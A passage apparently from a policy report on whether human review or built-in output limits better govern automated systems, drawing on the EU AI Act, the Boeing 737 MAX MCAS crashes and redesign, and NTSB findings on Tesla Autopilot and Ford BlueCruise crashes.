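Some financial regulators doubt that a human in the loop is the right tool. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, considered retaining overall accountability more important. A bank could meet that standard with a well-chosen limit, such as Citigroup's New York block on oversized baskets, because someone can be accountable for a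 system without approving each output.

Stricter standards for human review discourage token reviewers by making review more expensive, but they don't ensure that organisations hire better ones. Suppose the legal duties on automated decisions cost a company €2 per decision and a cursory review costs €1. The company saves €1 per decision by adding a reviewer, even one who catches nothing. If regulators accept only a careful review that costs €3, this saving disappears. The company might still pay for careful review to prevent expensive errors, but it might instead automate fully and accept the duties, or restrict the software until the rule no longer applies.

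Much depends on enforcement. A company that expects nobody to examine its reviewers' work can still pay €1 and claim the exemption. The Uber fine may worry companies with no human involvement more than those with nominal review, because a regulator can much more easily prove that there was no reviewer than that a reviewer had no influence.

### Laws that restrict the system directly

Lawmakers can also prohibit a use or an output outright. Article 5 of the AI Act bans practices such as some forms of social scoring, and several American states restrict AI therapy. The Dutch authority's draft cites a French law that prohibits algorithmic decisions in the legal domain.

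An EU ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 comes close to requiring limits on what AI systems can produce. It covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the law if it intends its system for this purpose, or if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against it. The EU's examples of safeguards include training a model to refuse requests, filtering content, controlling outputs, restricting use and giving people ways to report abuse. They do not include having a person approve each image.

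Limiting what a system can produce works well for child sexual abuse material because lawful exceptions are so narrow that blocking it does not affect ordinary users. Intimate images are harder to limit because the same picture may be lawful if the person in it has consented. A provider whose system is intended for such images therefore needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. Providers can comply without perfect safeguards if they use state-of-the-art measures that demonstrably prevent the prohibited output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

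Some of Article 5's other bans depend on whether a person is involved in the decision. The Act prohibits systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. It permits systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts about someone's involvement in a crime. A police force could therefore face either a ban or the duties for high-risk systems, depending on what its officers knew before they used the software.

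The Act restricts the use of live facial recognition in public places and also requires two forms of human control. Police may use it only for listed purposes and within set limits on time, place and the people they are looking for. A court or independent authority must authorise each use, and nobody may take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. In urgent cases, police can start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results.

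## The Boeing 737 MAX: from a pilot procedure to a limit on the software

After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave pilots a procedure for handling a fault in the aircraft. A second crash in March 2019 brought the death toll to 346, and the FAA then grounded the aircraft until Boeing had addressed the same fault by limiting what the software could do.

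### What the software did

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than the previous model, mounted higher and further forward. The FAA (2020) explains in its review of the aircraft that in a few unusual manoeuvres, such as flying close to a stall, the control column would have felt lighter than regulations allow. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

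MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It started when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, passed a threshold. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side, but a high reading from one was enough to start MCAS. A single command could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds.

Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the angle still appeared too high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after they released the switches. Each MCAS command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from its current position, so any movement the pilots had not reversed added up. If a pilot undid only 2 of the 2.5 degrees each time, the stabiliser would be 2 degrees out of position after four commands. Eventually the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with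 the control column.

Pilots could stop MCAS with two cutout switches on the central console, which disconnected the stabiliser's motor. They then had to adjust the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

### The first crash

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew flew to Jakarta with a newly fitted sensor that read about 20 degrees higher than the other one, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use the cutout switches, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The captain later reported several warnings to the maintenance team but did not mention the switches. Like the doctors who overrode a failing AI without reporting it, the crew protected their own flight but not the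 next one.

The next day a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The pilots countered each command, but only partly towards the end, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. All 189 people on board died.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. It rated this hazard "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating mattered because it determined how much protection the design needed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, examined the reasoning behind it. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four of Boeing's assumptions:

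- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to relieve the force on the control column, for example by readjusting the stabiliser.
- Pilots would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised in training.

These assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models. But they allowed Boeing to do less to prevent a fault when it trusted pilots to catch it.

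Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause the movement. The test therefore left out most of what a real crew would face, because a wrong angle-of-attack reading also disturbs other instruments. On the Lion Air flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to work out which of several problems to deal with first, which Boeing's test did not require of pilots.

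Boeing also expected pilots to recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser, an emergency they train for. But MCAS stopped after each command and started again five seconds after the pilots had corrected it, which may have made the pattern harder to recognise.

Boeing had some evidence against its assumptions. FAA guidance allows pilots four seconds to recognise and react to a runaway stabiliser. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing noted this in at least six internal documents. It was not required to tell the FAA or its customers, and the House committee found no evidence that it did.

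In June 2016 a Boeing employee asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was wrong, and an engineer answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another employee asked whether a test pilot's trouble with repeated activations was a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". Two years later, the Lion Air crew fought MCAS and ended up in a large mistrim. During development, Boeing had judged repeated activation to be no worse than a single one.

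### A procedure for pilots

The FAA received the first analysis of Lion Air's flight data on 4 November 2018, decided the next day that it had to act urgently, and issued an emergency directive on 7 November. The directive required pilots to follow the runaway stabiliser procedure if the nose kept moving down and certain other signs appeared. They had to set the stabiliser trim switches to "cutout" and leave them there for the rest of the flight.

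The directive did not mention MCAS. An earlier draft did, but the FAA removed the reference because it thought an unfamiliar name might confuse pilots in an emergency. Most pilots had never heard of MCAS because the FAA had agreed to Boeing's request to leave it out of the flight manual. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the House committee that the signs of a failing sensor differed significantly from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser. She thought pilots needed training on MCAS itself and an explanation of how it used the sensors. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after many had asked for information.

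The FAA calls the directive an interim action and says it told Boeing, immediately after issuing the directive, to address the software. In late November a Boeing official told the union for American Airlines pilots that the new software might take about six weeks. The FAA expected it by July 2019.

So the FAA had chosen supervision first and a limit second. It could impose a procedure nine days after the crash, while new software needed months of design and testing. Boeing could not remove MCAS either, because the aircraft did not meet the FAA's handling rules without it. Until the new software was ready, only stopping the flights could ensure that MCAS would not cause another crash.

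### The estimate of future crashes

In December 2018 FAA staff estimated the risk of leaving the software as it was. They assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly when MCAS activated by mistake, and that the fleet would have 4,800 aircraft and last 30 years. On these assumptions, they predicted more than 15 fatal crashes, or about one every two years, and over 2,900 deaths, even with the emergency directive in force.

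This forecast covered the fleet's whole lifetime and assumed nobody fixed the software, but the FAA planned to have it fixed within months. A rough calculation shows why the short-term risk might have looked acceptable. If 4,800 aircraft were in service throughout the 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one for every 9,600 aircraft-years (an aircraft-year is one aircraft in service for a year). The fleet had 387 aircraft by March 2019. A fleet of that size would accumulate about 258 aircraft-years in the roughly eight months between the estimate and the planned fix, which implies about a 3% chance of a crash. The true figure on the FAA's assumptions would be higher if the fleet took years to reach 4,800.

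But the result depends heavily on how many pilots fail:

| Pilots who fail to react properly | Chance of a crash within eight months |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | about 3% |
| 1 in 10 | about 24% |
| 1 in 2 | about 74% |

The FAA had little basis for choosing the first row. Investigators knew of two flights on which MCAS had activated because of a wrong reading, and one of them had crashed. Two flights are too few to estimate a failure rate, especially as investigators looked at both because of the crash, but they give little support to the idea that 99 pilots in 100 would cope. The FAA had concluded from the other flight that an average crew with no prior knowledge of MCAS could sort out the problem using existing procedures, although that crew had a third pilot to help.

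The committee could not establish which senior FAA leaders knew about the estimate. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, said he was not familiar with its details.

### Why flights continued

Bahrami explained that the design relied on pilots to intervene, telling the committee's staff that "pilots are part of the system, and we rely on the pilots". When they listed what the FAA had learned after the crash, including the reliance on a single sensor, he said none of it had raised serious red flags for him. In February 2019 the FAA described the Lion Air crash to two members of Congress as a "one-off".

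Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA after both crashes, gave a different reason, testifying that the agency had not known the root cause. He later confirmed in writing that the FAA knew after the Lion Air crash that a faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down. By the time it issued the directive, the agency had decided that the permanent solution was a design change. Uncertainty about the rest of the accident may have made the FAA reluctant to ground the aircraft, but it already understood this hazard well enough to want the software changed.

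The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also documents commercial pressures, mainly on Boeing. The company was competing with Airbus's A320neo and wanted to control costs, keep to its schedule and avoid slowing the production line. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who checked designs on the FAA's behalf said they had experienced undue pressure.

One of Boeing's main goals was for pilots of the older 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, because less training made the aircraft cheaper for airlines. In 2013 Boeing staff discussed describing MCAS as part of an existing system, which would avoid closer scrutiny during certification and extra training. The committee found that Boeing left out another safety technology, a backup method of calculating airspeed, partly because it might have put the training goal at risk.

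Boeing therefore relied on pilots as the safeguard while it had a financial reason not to prepare them. At the meeting with the American Airlines pilots, a Boeing official said that MCAS and a trained pilot worked together as one system. A union official replied that the Lion Air pilots "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane". The committee thinks both Boeing and the FAA overemphasised those pilots' mistakes. If so, the pilots are an example of Elish's moral crumple zone.

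Boeing kept to its training goal after the crash. In January 2019 it proposed that pilots moving to the MAX learn about MCAS only from written material, and stated that the system did not affect flight safety. On 1 March the FAA agreed to evaluate the proposal, with tests planned for 13 March, but warned that the evaluation was at Boeing's own risk.

It is harder to show that commercial pressure also influenced the decision to keep the aircraft flying. In a draft survey from 2020, many of the FAA's aviation safety staff said their leaders were too concerned with the industry's business goals. The committee describes several other cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's experts in Boeing's favour. These findings make commercial influence plausible, but Bahrami's trust in pilots could also explain the decision. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft with the original software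 between the two crashes.

### The second crash

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Shortly afterwards, the reading from the captain's angle sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees higher than the other sensor's. The captain's control column shook, and the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds.

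The captain partly corrected this, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. The captain fully reversed the second command but not what remained of the first. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and appear to have used them, as the FAA's directive required. This stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser in the wrong position, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level.

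About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief nose-up adjustments by the pilots, which suggests they had turned the switches back on. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

The NTSB compared all three flights and found that each crew responded differently, and none as Boeing had assumed. It recommended that the FAA make manufacturers consider every alert a fault might trigger before assuming that pilots will respond correctly. It also called for better ways to tell pilots which problem to deal with first. Manufacturers would still rely on pilots under these recommendations, but more realistically. But the NTSB also cited the widely accepted industry principle that designers should limit the consequences of any human error.

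### The redesign

The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019 and allowed it to fly again in November 2020. By then Boeing had changed the software in several ways:

| | Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A high reading from one sensor could start MCAS | MCAS cannot use a reading that differs from the other sensor's by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Repetition | MCAS could start again five seconds after each pilot correction | MCAS can activate once, and again only after the angle has returned to a low value |
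| Size | Each command added a fixed movement, wherever the stabiliser was | MCAS stops while the pilots can still control the nose with the column alone |
| Other computer faults | A very unlikely fault required pilots to react in time | The two flight computers check each other and shut down wrong commands |
| Alert when the angle sensors disagree | Worked on fewer than 20% of aircraft | Works on all aircraft |

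The first change alone would probably have kept MCAS from activating on both crash flights, because the sensors differed by about 20 degrees on one and 59 on the other. Boeing set the threshold at 5.5 degrees to allow for normal differences between the two sides of the aircraft. Normal and dangerous values were far apart, as they were for Citigroup's limit on oversized orders in New York.

The second and third changes matter if both sensors are wrong in the same way, because comparing their readings would not reveal the error. MCAS could then still push the nose down by mistake, but only once and not far enough to take control away from the pilots. Like the shut-off circuit on the Therac-25, these limits work whatever caused the wrong command.

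The limits on MCAS also do little harm if they block it when it isn't needed to prevent a crash. The pilots see a message that requires no action, and tests showed that the aircraft's basic behaviour in a stall met the rules with or without MCAS. By contrast, a hospital that blocks a drug by mistake may delay a patient's treatment for days.

The FAA also adopted a stricter principle for the stabiliser system. After any foreseeable failure, safe flight must not depend on "the timeliness of the flightcrew" in carrying out an emergency procedure. British nuclear regulators similarly do not count on operators during the first half-hour of an accident.

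While reviewing the redesign, Boeing and the FAA found that an extremely unlikely fault in a flight computer, unrelated to the angle sensors, could also move the stabiliser and require a quick response from the pilots. Under the old approach, Boeing might have relied on the runaway stabiliser procedure. Instead it added the cross-check between the two computers.

Pilots still have an important role. Boeing added or revised eight emergency procedures, and American pilots had to complete special training, including a simulator session, before flying the aircraft again. Boeing had tried to spare its customers the expense of that session. The FAA thus followed the order of precedence in engineering standards, which puts design changes first and uses procedures and training for the risks that remain.

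In the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), an independent panel of experts found the redesign safe once Boeing and the FAA had dealt with 11 points, several of them about checklists and training. The panel left a few broader questions open, including how to prioritise the alert for disagreeing airspeeds to help pilots decide what to do first when several warnings appear together. The limits on MCAS were in place before the aircraft flew again, but the problem of many alerts at once, which Boeing had left out of its simulator tests, still needed a longer-term solution.

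### The dispute over the Ethiopian crew

Ethiopian investigators concluded that MCAS had made Flight 302 unrecoverable. The NTSB, which took part in the investigation because the aircraft was American-made, disagreed. It says it published its objections in December 2022 because the Ethiopian bureau had left them out of its final report (NTSB, 2022).

The NTSB accepted that MCAS was part of the probable cause. AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report* explains that the agency also wanted the bureau to acknowledge the crew's handling of the emergency. The NTSB considered the pilots' response, their management of engine thrust and the airline's training contributing factors. Thrust matters because the stabiliser has more effect at higher speeds, so the same wrong setting pushes the nose down harder. The NTSB (2023) published further comments the following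 month. Its chair told a reporter that the Ethiopian report contained errors, according to The Jakarta Post's *NTSB rebukes Ethiopia over Boeing 737 MAX report* (2023).

Evidence supports the NTSB's view. The directive required pilots to leave the cutout switches off, and if the crew had done so, MCAS could not have pushed the nose down the last time. The captain had reportedly not trained on the airline's 737 MAX simulator, and the first officer had held a commercial licence for only three months.

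The Ethiopian Airlines captain had flown 737s for more than 5,500 hours. The two Lion Air pilots, who also lost control, had over 5,100 and 4,200 hours on 737s. Dan Carey, then president of the American Airlines pilots' union, told Congress that nobody could support the claim that American-trained pilots would have avoided the accidents.

Both sides could be partly right. A better-prepared crew might have saved Flight 302, but it was still a mistake to let the aircraft's safety depend on every crew responding correctly. The FAA estimated that there would be 15 crashes even if 99 pilots in 100 did so. Better training might have reduced the number who failed, but it could not have stopped a faulty sensor from setting off MCAS.

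### What forced the change

The FAA did not ground the MAX immediately after Flight 302 crashed. On 11 March it told other countries' regulators that it had no data to draw conclusions from. By the next day China, Britain, France, Germany, Australia and several other countries had grounded the aircraft. That evening the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, said its review gave "no basis to order grounding the aircraft".

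Early on 13 March, FAA staff finished analysing satellite data on the flight and found that its path resembled that of the Lion Air flight. Investigators at the crash site had also found a part showing that the flaps were up, a condition for MCAS to activate. Boeing presented the comparison to Bahrami that morning. He told Elwell that they needed to ground the fleet, and the FAA did so at three o'clock that afternoon.

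The FAA attributes its decision to this evidence of a link between the two crashes. Pressure from abroad may also have contributed, since the United States was increasingly isolated in letting the aircraft fly. Either way, the FAA had demanded stronger evidence for stopping the flights than for relying on pilots. It accepted without testing that 99 pilots in 100 would cope, but waited for physical evidence of a second MCAS failure before grounding the fleet.

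Boeing had already begun work on the software after the first crash. The second crash led the FAA to ask for broader changes, and it meant that airlines could no longer fly the aircraft while they waited for them. The work took two years, although a Boeing official had expected it to take about six weeks.

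## Driver assistance: monitoring drivers or restricting where cars steer themselves

The FAA kept the 737 MAX grounded until Boeing had limited its software, but the US car regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), does not approve cars before they go on sale. Carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, and no federal standard covers the performance of systems that steer under a driver's supervision. Carmakers have therefore largely decided for themselves how closely to monitor drivers and where to let the cars steer.

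### What Level 2 means

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, also called partial automation, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver watches the road for hazards and takes over when the automation fails. Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2 systems. From Level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving while it is on, although at Level 3 a person must be ready to take over when the system signals.

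Every such system has an operational design domain, the conditions its maker designed it for, such as types of road, speeds, weather and light. If a system cannot detect traffic crossing its path, its maker could define the domain as motorways, which cars join and leave only by ramps. The maker could then impose an output limit by building the car so that the system switches on only there. If the maker only describes the domain in the owner's manual, it relies on the driver to read the manual and follow it.

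A system's level of automation affects how the government treats it. NHTSA (2020) describes Level 2 as technology that assists drivers but leaves them fully responsible for driving. Federal policy on automated vehicles has concentrated on Levels 3 to 5. A carmaker that keeps the driver in charge therefore gets less scrutiny, much as a supplier of clinical software can avoid FDA review by leaving the final step to a doctor. But SAE's levels describe only how driving is divided between the person and the system. They do not determine who pays after a crash, and NHTSA can act against a dangerous defect at any level.

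### Two requests after Williston

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot was travelling at 74 mph on a divided highway near Williston, Florida, when a truck turned left across its path. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died. Neither he nor the car had braked. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a truck crossing in front of it.

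Autopilot judged whether the driver was paying attention by measuring the turning force of his hands on the steering wheel. During the 37 minutes it was on in his last trip, it detected his hands for a total of 25 seconds, though a very light touch may not register. It displayed seven warnings and followed six of them with a chime. The warnings never reached the next stage, a louder chime, so Autopilot stayed on.

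The NTSB divided Tesla's restrictions into hard constraints, which the car enforced, and soft ones, which Tesla only gave as written instructions. The car would not start Autopilot unless the driver's seat belt was fastened, and on a road without a central divider it would not cruise at more than 5 mph over the speed limit. But Tesla restricted automatic steering to roads with entry and exit ramps only through an instruction in the owner's manual. The software already used the type of road to set a maximum speed, so Tesla could have used the same information to decide whether to allow automatic steering. On the road where the driver died, which had a central divider but also junctions, the software would have let him cruise at 90 mph.

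The NTSB asked Tesla and five other makers of Level 2 cars to limit their driver-assistance systems so that drivers could not use them outside the conditions they were designed for. It also asked the companies to improve supervision by finding a better way than steering force to tell whether a driver was paying attention.

### Tesla's answers

Tesla did more to improve supervision than to limit where drivers could use Autopilot. In September 2016, a year before the NTSB made its requests, Tesla updated the software to warn drivers sooner. At speeds above 45 mph, the software in the crashed car could wait up to five minutes before warning the driver, and the new version waited two or three. A driver who needed three warnings also lost automatic steering for an hour, or until restarting the car.

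These changes did not prevent a crash in Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018. Autopilot steered a Tesla out of its lane and into the space between the highway and an exit. Less than six seconds later, the car hit a crash barrier that an earlier accident had damaged, and the driver died. The NTSB concluded that he had probably been distracted by a game on his phone. In the last 15 minutes of the drive, his hands had come off the wheel several times for more than ten seconds, but the car had given no warning because it allowed up to three minutes of hands-free driving on some highways.

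Tesla shortened the intervals again. By 2020 a driver got a warning after ten seconds at 90 mph, in which time the car travels a quarter of a mile, and after a minute at 25 mph. Tesla told the NTSB that its cars in Europe met a rule requiring a warning within 15 seconds, so the longer American intervals were a choice.

Tesla replied to the request for a limit by saying that operational design domains did not apply to Level 2 systems because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It said drivers could safely use Autopilot on divided and undivided roads as long as they stayed attentive and ready to take over. The other five makers described steps they were taking to limit use.

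Tesla's answer fits the definition of Level 2, but it assumes an attentive driver. By then the NTSB had investigated four crashes involving Autopilot and found that the driver was not properly supervising the system in any of them. One, in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019, closely resembled the Williston crash. A truck pulled out of a private driveway into the path of a Tesla travelling at 68 mph, and neither the driver nor the car reacted. More than 34 side roads and driveways met the highway within five miles of the crash. The NTSB wrote that Tesla had created "a system designed to fail" because it relied completely on drivers' attention and judgement.

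The four crashes show that Tesla had good reason to expect another crash like the one in Williston, because it still allowed Autopilot on the same roads even though the system could not detect crossing traffic. Four crashes are not enough to tell how many attentive drivers used Autopilot safely on such roads.

### Why NHTSA would not check the limits

The NTSB investigates accidents but cannot regulate carmakers, so after Williston it also asked NHTSA to develop a way of verifying that makers had built in such limits. NHTSA replied that it had no plans to do so, but would act if it found a defect. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, NTSB chairman Sumwalt (2019) told a Senate committee that this approach was "misguided" because it was reactive.

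The NTSB repeated the request after Mountain View. In June 2020 NHTSA gave its reasons for refusing:

- A system's domain has many dimensions, including weather, traffic and light, and each would need its own test.
- Level 2 systems differ widely, and makers can change them at any time by sending out new software.
- Federal standards have to be objective and practicable, and one standard for every system might be impossible to write.
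- If a car will steer itself only on mapped roads, inspectors cannot test its other safeguards on a closed track.

NHTSA added that a fully attentive driver is supposed to manage these conditions anyway. It also said it had not found grounds for a defect investigation of Autopilot.

The practical objections are serious, but they mostly concern a single method for every system and every condition. A narrower rule could have required makers to block a system on any type of road their own manuals rule out. This would have covered the Williston and Delray Beach crashes. NHTSA could have checked compliance by trying to switch the system on where it should be blocked, which does not require a test track.

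### The 2023 recall

NHTSA opened a defect investigation in August 2021, after Teslas on Autopilot had hit emergency vehicles parked at the scenes of earlier accidents. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, although it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. Tesla sent the remedy as a software update, so owners did not have to visit a garage.

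The update made the visual warnings more prominent and added checks on drivers when they switched on automatic steering, used it away from motorways or approached traffic lights and stop signs. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would temporarily lose the feature. Seven years after the Williston crash, Tesla had again strengthened supervision without confining automatic steering to the roads it was designed for, so drivers still decided where to use it.

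NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a part. It immediately opened a second investigation into whether the recall was adequate, because cars with the recall update had also crashed and its early tests had raised concerns. According to NHTSA, owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse that part.

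### Ford's BlueCruise

Ford's BlueCruise has both safeguards that the NTSB had asked other carmakers for. It allows hands-free driving only on motorways that Ford has approved and mapped in detail, and a camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes. Yet two Fords in hands-free mode hit stationary cars within nine days in 2024, killing three people. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) explains how the drivers got past the camera.

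In San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February, the driver was looking at the navigation screen. The camera was set to warn him if he looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. In the five seconds before the crash, he glanced at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The glances were too short for him to notice the stopped car, but each one restarted the five-second count.

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, sets a stricter test for its top ratings. The car has to warn a driver who looks away for a total of ten seconds in any 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver had looked away for between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds, so a system that met this standard should have warned him about how much he was looking away. He might not have responded, though. The Ford had already warned him twice, the second time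 eight seconds before the crash, when he was about 270 metres away.

In Philadelphia on 3 March, the driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using her phone. The camera had recorded her as looking ahead for the last five seconds. Investigators put another person in the same position in a similar car, with a phone resting on top of the steering wheel. Whenever they looked at the phone, the system classified them as looking through the windscreen.

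The two drivers were also the main safeguard against a hazard that Ford knew its cars handled badly. Above 65 mph, BlueCruise's cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford told investigators that it would not expect the car's separate automatic emergency braking to react to a stationary car at high speed in the dark. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph threshold. Ford nevertheless let drivers use the system hands-free at up to 80 mph, and with their hands on the wheel at up to 113 mph.

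Ford defended the threshold to the NTSB as a way to avoid false alarms, and considered its approach consistent with the rest of the industry's. At long range, sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for nothing endangers the traffic behind. That risk is a good reason not to brake for every doubtful object, but it is also a reason to limit the speed at which the car may steer itself. With a 65 mph cap, the cruise control could still have responded to stationary cars, though the sensors might have missed them. However, a car held to 65 mph on a 70 mph motorway is slower than much of the traffic, and some drivers would have switched the system off.

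The NTSB also criticised Ford for letting drivers use BlueCruise with automatic emergency braking turned off, although neither driver had turned it off. It also objected that Ford let drivers use hands-free mode in roadworks with a reduced speed limit, and did not require them to use its speed-limiting cruise control, which they could still set to as much as 20 mph above the limit.

The Philadelphia crash shows how little that last setting restricts. The Ford was travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit, so the speed-limiting feature cannot have been on. Even if Ford had made the feature compulsory, the 20 mph allowance would have let the car travel at 65 mph. The same car has about twice as much kinetic energy at 65 mph as at 45 mph, and about 2.6 times as much at 72 mph. The NTSB thought that at 45 mph the car would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce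 the force of the crash.

In letters sent in April, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is on, reduce the speed allowance, and make the camera detect phones and repeated short glances. It asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring in all new Level 2 cars, and the Department of Transportation for guidelines that include maximum speeds based on what each system can handle. It requested replies within 90 days, but its recommendations are not binding.

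### Which limit would have applied

| Crash | Where the system was on | What the driver was doing | Limit that might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 (Tesla) | Divided highway with junctions | Not paying attention, for unknown reasons | Only roads without crossing traffic |
| Mountain View, 2018 (Tesla) | Highway with faded lane markings | Probably playing a game on a phone | Only roads with clear markings |
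| Delray Beach, 2019 (Tesla) | Highway with many driveways | Did not react to a crossing truck | Only roads without crossing traffic |
| San Antonio, 2024 (Ford) | Approved motorway | Looking at the navigation screen | A lower maximum speed |
| Philadelphia, 2024 (Ford) | Approved motorway with roadworks | Impaired, and probably using a phone | A maximum speed tied to the posted limit |

A limit on the type of road would have kept the system off in only two of these crashes. Those drivers might still have hit the trucks, but they would have been steering and had more reason to look ahead. The other three crashes happened on the kind of road where makers expect people to use these systems, so the makers would have needed limits tied to speed or lane markings, or monitoring that worked.

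Makers can also design the steering so that drivers have more to do. The NTSB cites research in which drivers stayed more engaged when they shared the steering with the system and it held the lane less precisely. Drivers seem less engaged with smoother systems. In one study, drivers did more unrelated things when using a later generation of one maker's system than an earlier one, because the later one steered for longer without interruption. In a survey of owners of three brands, the share who were comfortable treating their car as self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% by brand.

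### A paid supervisor in Tempe

The software in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, was meant to do all the driving, so the car was not a Level 2 system. The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for supervising its safety drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. According to Sumwalt, Uber had also increased the risk by switching off the Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber.

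Uber had more control over its supervisor than Tesla or Ford has over a customer. It could train her, watch recordings of her at work and put a second person in the car. If supervision failed under those conditions, carmakers have less reason to rely on owners to supervise their cars while driving home from work.

### What restriction would cost

Carmakers' main argument against restriction is that driver assistance prevents crashes, so limiting where drivers can use it will lead to more of them. Tesla publishes figures that show fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot on than with it off.

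Crash rates per assisted mile can make a system look safer than it is, because people use it mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer anyway. Suppose a system has no effect on crashes, and cars crash once every 2 million miles on motorways and once every 500,000 miles elsewhere. If drivers do 90% of their assisted miles on motorways, they will crash about once every 1.5 million assisted miles. If they do only 40% of their unassisted miles on motorways, they will crash about once every 700,000 unassisted miles, so the system will appear to cut the crash rate by more than half.

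Government figures have had problems too. In 2017 NHTSA reported that the crash rate of Teslas had fallen by almost 40% after they received automatic steering. An independent statistician later obtained the data and found that the mileage records were incomplete for most of the cars. Among the cars with complete records, the crash rate had gone up.

NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems since 2021, but the NTSB thinks the resulting database is probably incomplete. Ford's cars did not alert the company when an airbag went off, so Ford could learn of a crash late or not at all. A carmaker whose cars report crashes automatically will learn of more crashes, and may look worse than a competitor whose cars do not. The database also does not record how many miles people drive with each system on, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from it. In 2025 NHTSA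 dropped a plan to make cars record more data about these systems, although the EU already requires new cars to record what their safety systems were doing before a crash.

The public can see even less. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash in Missouri. Tesla confirmed in a filing that driver assistance was on, but the filing was partly redacted. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported the same problem with federal records in November.

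Another weakness in the argument that restriction would cause more deaths is that emergency braking and collision warnings work separately from automatic steering, and makers design them for every kind of road. A car that cannot steer itself on a road with junctions can still brake for the car in front. In NHTSA's tests after Williston, Tesla's emergency braking prevented most rear-end collisions. To show that a road limit would cause more deaths, a maker would need evidence that, on the excluded roads, automatic steering prevents crashes that emergency braking does not.

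A mistaken limit also does little harm if it applies before the system starts, because the driver keeps driving. It is riskier if it makes the car stop steering halfway round a bend, so the car has to hand over control early and clearly.

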